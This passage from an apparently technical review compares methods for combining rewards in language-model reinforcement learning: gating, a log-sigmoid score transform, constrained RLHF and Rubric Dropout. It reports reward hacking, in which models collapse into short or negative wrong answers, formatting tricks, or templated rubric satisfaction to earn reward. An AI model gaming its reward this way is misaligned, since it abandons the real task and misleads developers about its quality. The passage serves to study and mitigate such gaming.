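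Li and colleagues trained the 1.7B model with secondary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the negative-answer reward. This reward took over later when its weight was smaller, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and 2–3% correct, compared with 31% correct after training on correctness alone.

The 4B model is an exception, since a weight of 0.1 on negative answers barely harmed it. That run may have been too short to show the harm. A 30B model trained on an equal average of the same two rewards kept pace with correctness-only training for most of its run, then fell from about 70% accuracy to 4%.

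A KL penalty did not offer a good compromise either. With a coefficient of 0.01, training on the equal average still collapsed, and with a coefficient of 1, the models barely learned.

### Paying for a secondary goal only when the main one is met

The last row of the table shows trust-anchored gating, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose. At their usual setting, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of length, so a model can no longer gain reward by giving a short wrong answer.

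The 4B model's responses became 44% shorter than with correctness-only training, but the share of problems it solved fell by 5.3 percentage points. The 1.7B model's responses became 33% shorter, and its share fell by 2.8 points. With the negative-answer reward, gating did about as well as leaving that reward out. In programming, the gated 4B model solved as many problems as the one trained on correctness alone, and its programs ran about 11% faster.

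Rewarding brevity reduced accuracy more for two Llama models. Training on correctness alone gave both an accuracy of 76.6%, while gating gave 65.7% and 62.7%. The gate stops the model from abandoning correctness, but a short correct answer still gets a higher reward than a long one, and some problems need long solutions.

Li and colleagues automate the choice of which reward comes first by training the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measuring the KL divergence per token. They give priority to the reward that moved the model least, on the theory that exploits require unusual outputs. They call this reward the anchor, though it is part of the training reward, not an outside check. The method selected correctness every time, because the secondary rewards moved the models 2.8 to 23 times as far.

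I expect this test to fail when a secondary reward is easy for the starting model. A format check that 99% of responses pass gives the model almost nothing to learn, so it would cause little movement and the test could rank it above correctness. Developers who already know which goal matters most can skip the test. The gate also works only if the primary reward is sound. In these experiments, that reward came from known answers and unit tests. If a judge supplied it instead, the judge's mistakes could pass through the gate.

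### Making further gains count less

A gentler approach is to reduce the reward for improving on a goal that a response already meets. Wang and colleagues, who combined rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, replace each Bradley–Terry score r with

u = log[1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))]

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer that counts as good enough. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. Well below the reference, u rises almost one for one with r. Above it, u quickly levels off.

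Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL penalty of 1, training on the raw scores increases the probability of the second response relative to the first by a factor of about 10. With the transformed scores, the factor is only 1.01.

The transformation also favors balanced responses. A response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two goals has the same total raw score as one that beats it 45% of the time on one goal and 99% on the other. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other. If the judgments on the two goals are independent for a given response, the product is the probability that it beats the reference on both.

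In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores in best-of-K selection with up to 191 candidates and in reinforcement learning. The advantage was largest at high KL divergence. Models trained on a single transformed reward also relied less on two known exploits (formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional). The researchers scored the combined results with a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it could have shared some of the training rewards' errors.

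Li and colleagues later found that the transformation did not prevent the takeover, but their test could not have shown a benefit because each reward was either 0 or 1. Each transformed reward then also has just two values, so satisfying a second goal adds exactly as much as satisfying the first, as in a plain sum. GRPO's standardization removes any remaining difference from that sum. The result is therefore weak evidence about graded scores, for which the transformation was designed.

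### Limits on each reward

Another approach is to stop raising a reward once doing so is no longer useful. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied rewards made of several parts and found that the correlation between the parts affects how far developers can raise each one before quality falls. They use the scores at which quality starts to fall as constraints and let the weights adjust during training. In such methods, a reward's weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, goes up while the reward's average score is below the target and down when it is above.

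The targets are hard to find. Wang and colleagues object that finding them requires checks against the true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later reimplemented the method and found its target by maximizing the reward without a KL penalty and comparing the results with a gold model. It also changed the rule for updating the weights, because the original rule reacted too slowly when scores crossed the target. Moskovitz and colleagues offer a method that searches for the targets during a single training run.

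*Safe RLHF* (2023) provides evidence that adjustable weights can work better than fixed ones. It tested seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, on a measure of harm. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but improved the model less than a weight that adjusted according to the average harm score.

A limit on average harm still allows individual harmful responses, since many harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that the usual guarantees for adjustable weights hold only on average. It replaces these weights with a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds the limit.

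*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows how closely training can meet a constraint. It maximized a safety score while requiring an average helpfulness score of at least −0.6473. Helpfulness rose from −0.8867 to −0.6479, just below the minimum, and safety rose from −1.90 to −1.60. Both scores came from learned reward models, so the results are evidence that training can control the scores, but they don't show that the answers improved.

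In Li and colleagues' tests, a version of the constrained method did no better than an equal average on the Qwen models. This version required at least half of the responses to earn the secondary reward. Once nearly all responses earned it, the secondary weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The models still didn't recover, probably because they now wrote almost only guesses, leaving few real solutions to reinforce. The method did better with Llama models and the brevity reward, keeping accuracy above 60%. These results don't directly test Moskovitz and colleagues' idea, because this version set a minimum for the secondary reward, whereas they aim to keep rewards from going too high.

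### Scoring on random subsets of criteria

A rubric may contain dozens of small goals, some of which a model can satisfy with a template. Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra compute.

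On average, dropout shrinks every response's lead over its group by the same proportion, so the trade-off between goals doesn't change, but some leads become less reliable. Suppose two responses each lead by 10 points, one from a single 10-point criterion and the other from ten 1-point criteria. If dropout removes each criterion with 50% probability, both leads average 5 points, but their standard deviations are 5 and 1.6. An exploit that depends on one criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than a broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and do not claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

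They tested the method on medical and science questions, using a stronger judge to measure quality. The table shows the judge's average score for an 8-billion-parameter model late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Peak scores hardly differed on medical questions, so dropout helped there by reducing the later decline. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The advantage lasted through two full passes over the training data. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria lowered the score to 27.7, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

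Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most. This scored 27.0 on medical questions, worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Responses may differ most on the criteria that a model is currently learning to exploit.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them as a block raises this to 50%. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across both subjects and three model sizes.

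Most of these results come from single training runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. In the one setting with repeated runs, two runs of ordinary dropout with a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions scored 26.2 and 23.1. That 3.1-point difference is larger than every gain from block dropout and larger than the 8-billion-parameter model's gain on medical questions. The 7-point gain on science questions is harder to attribute to chance.

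Dropout was much less effective when Li and colleagues applied it to two rewards, dropping the secondary one for half of the groups. With the brevity reward, accuracy was 17% for the 1.7B model and 20% for the 4B model, compared with 31% and 50% after training on correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, the smaller model collapsed and the larger one did not, as also happened with a secondary weight of 0.1. The weaker effect is expected, because dropping one of two equally weighted rewards half the time still gives it an average weight of 25%. With a medical rubric of about 30 criteria, by contrast, a model that satisfies only one criterion usually earns very little.
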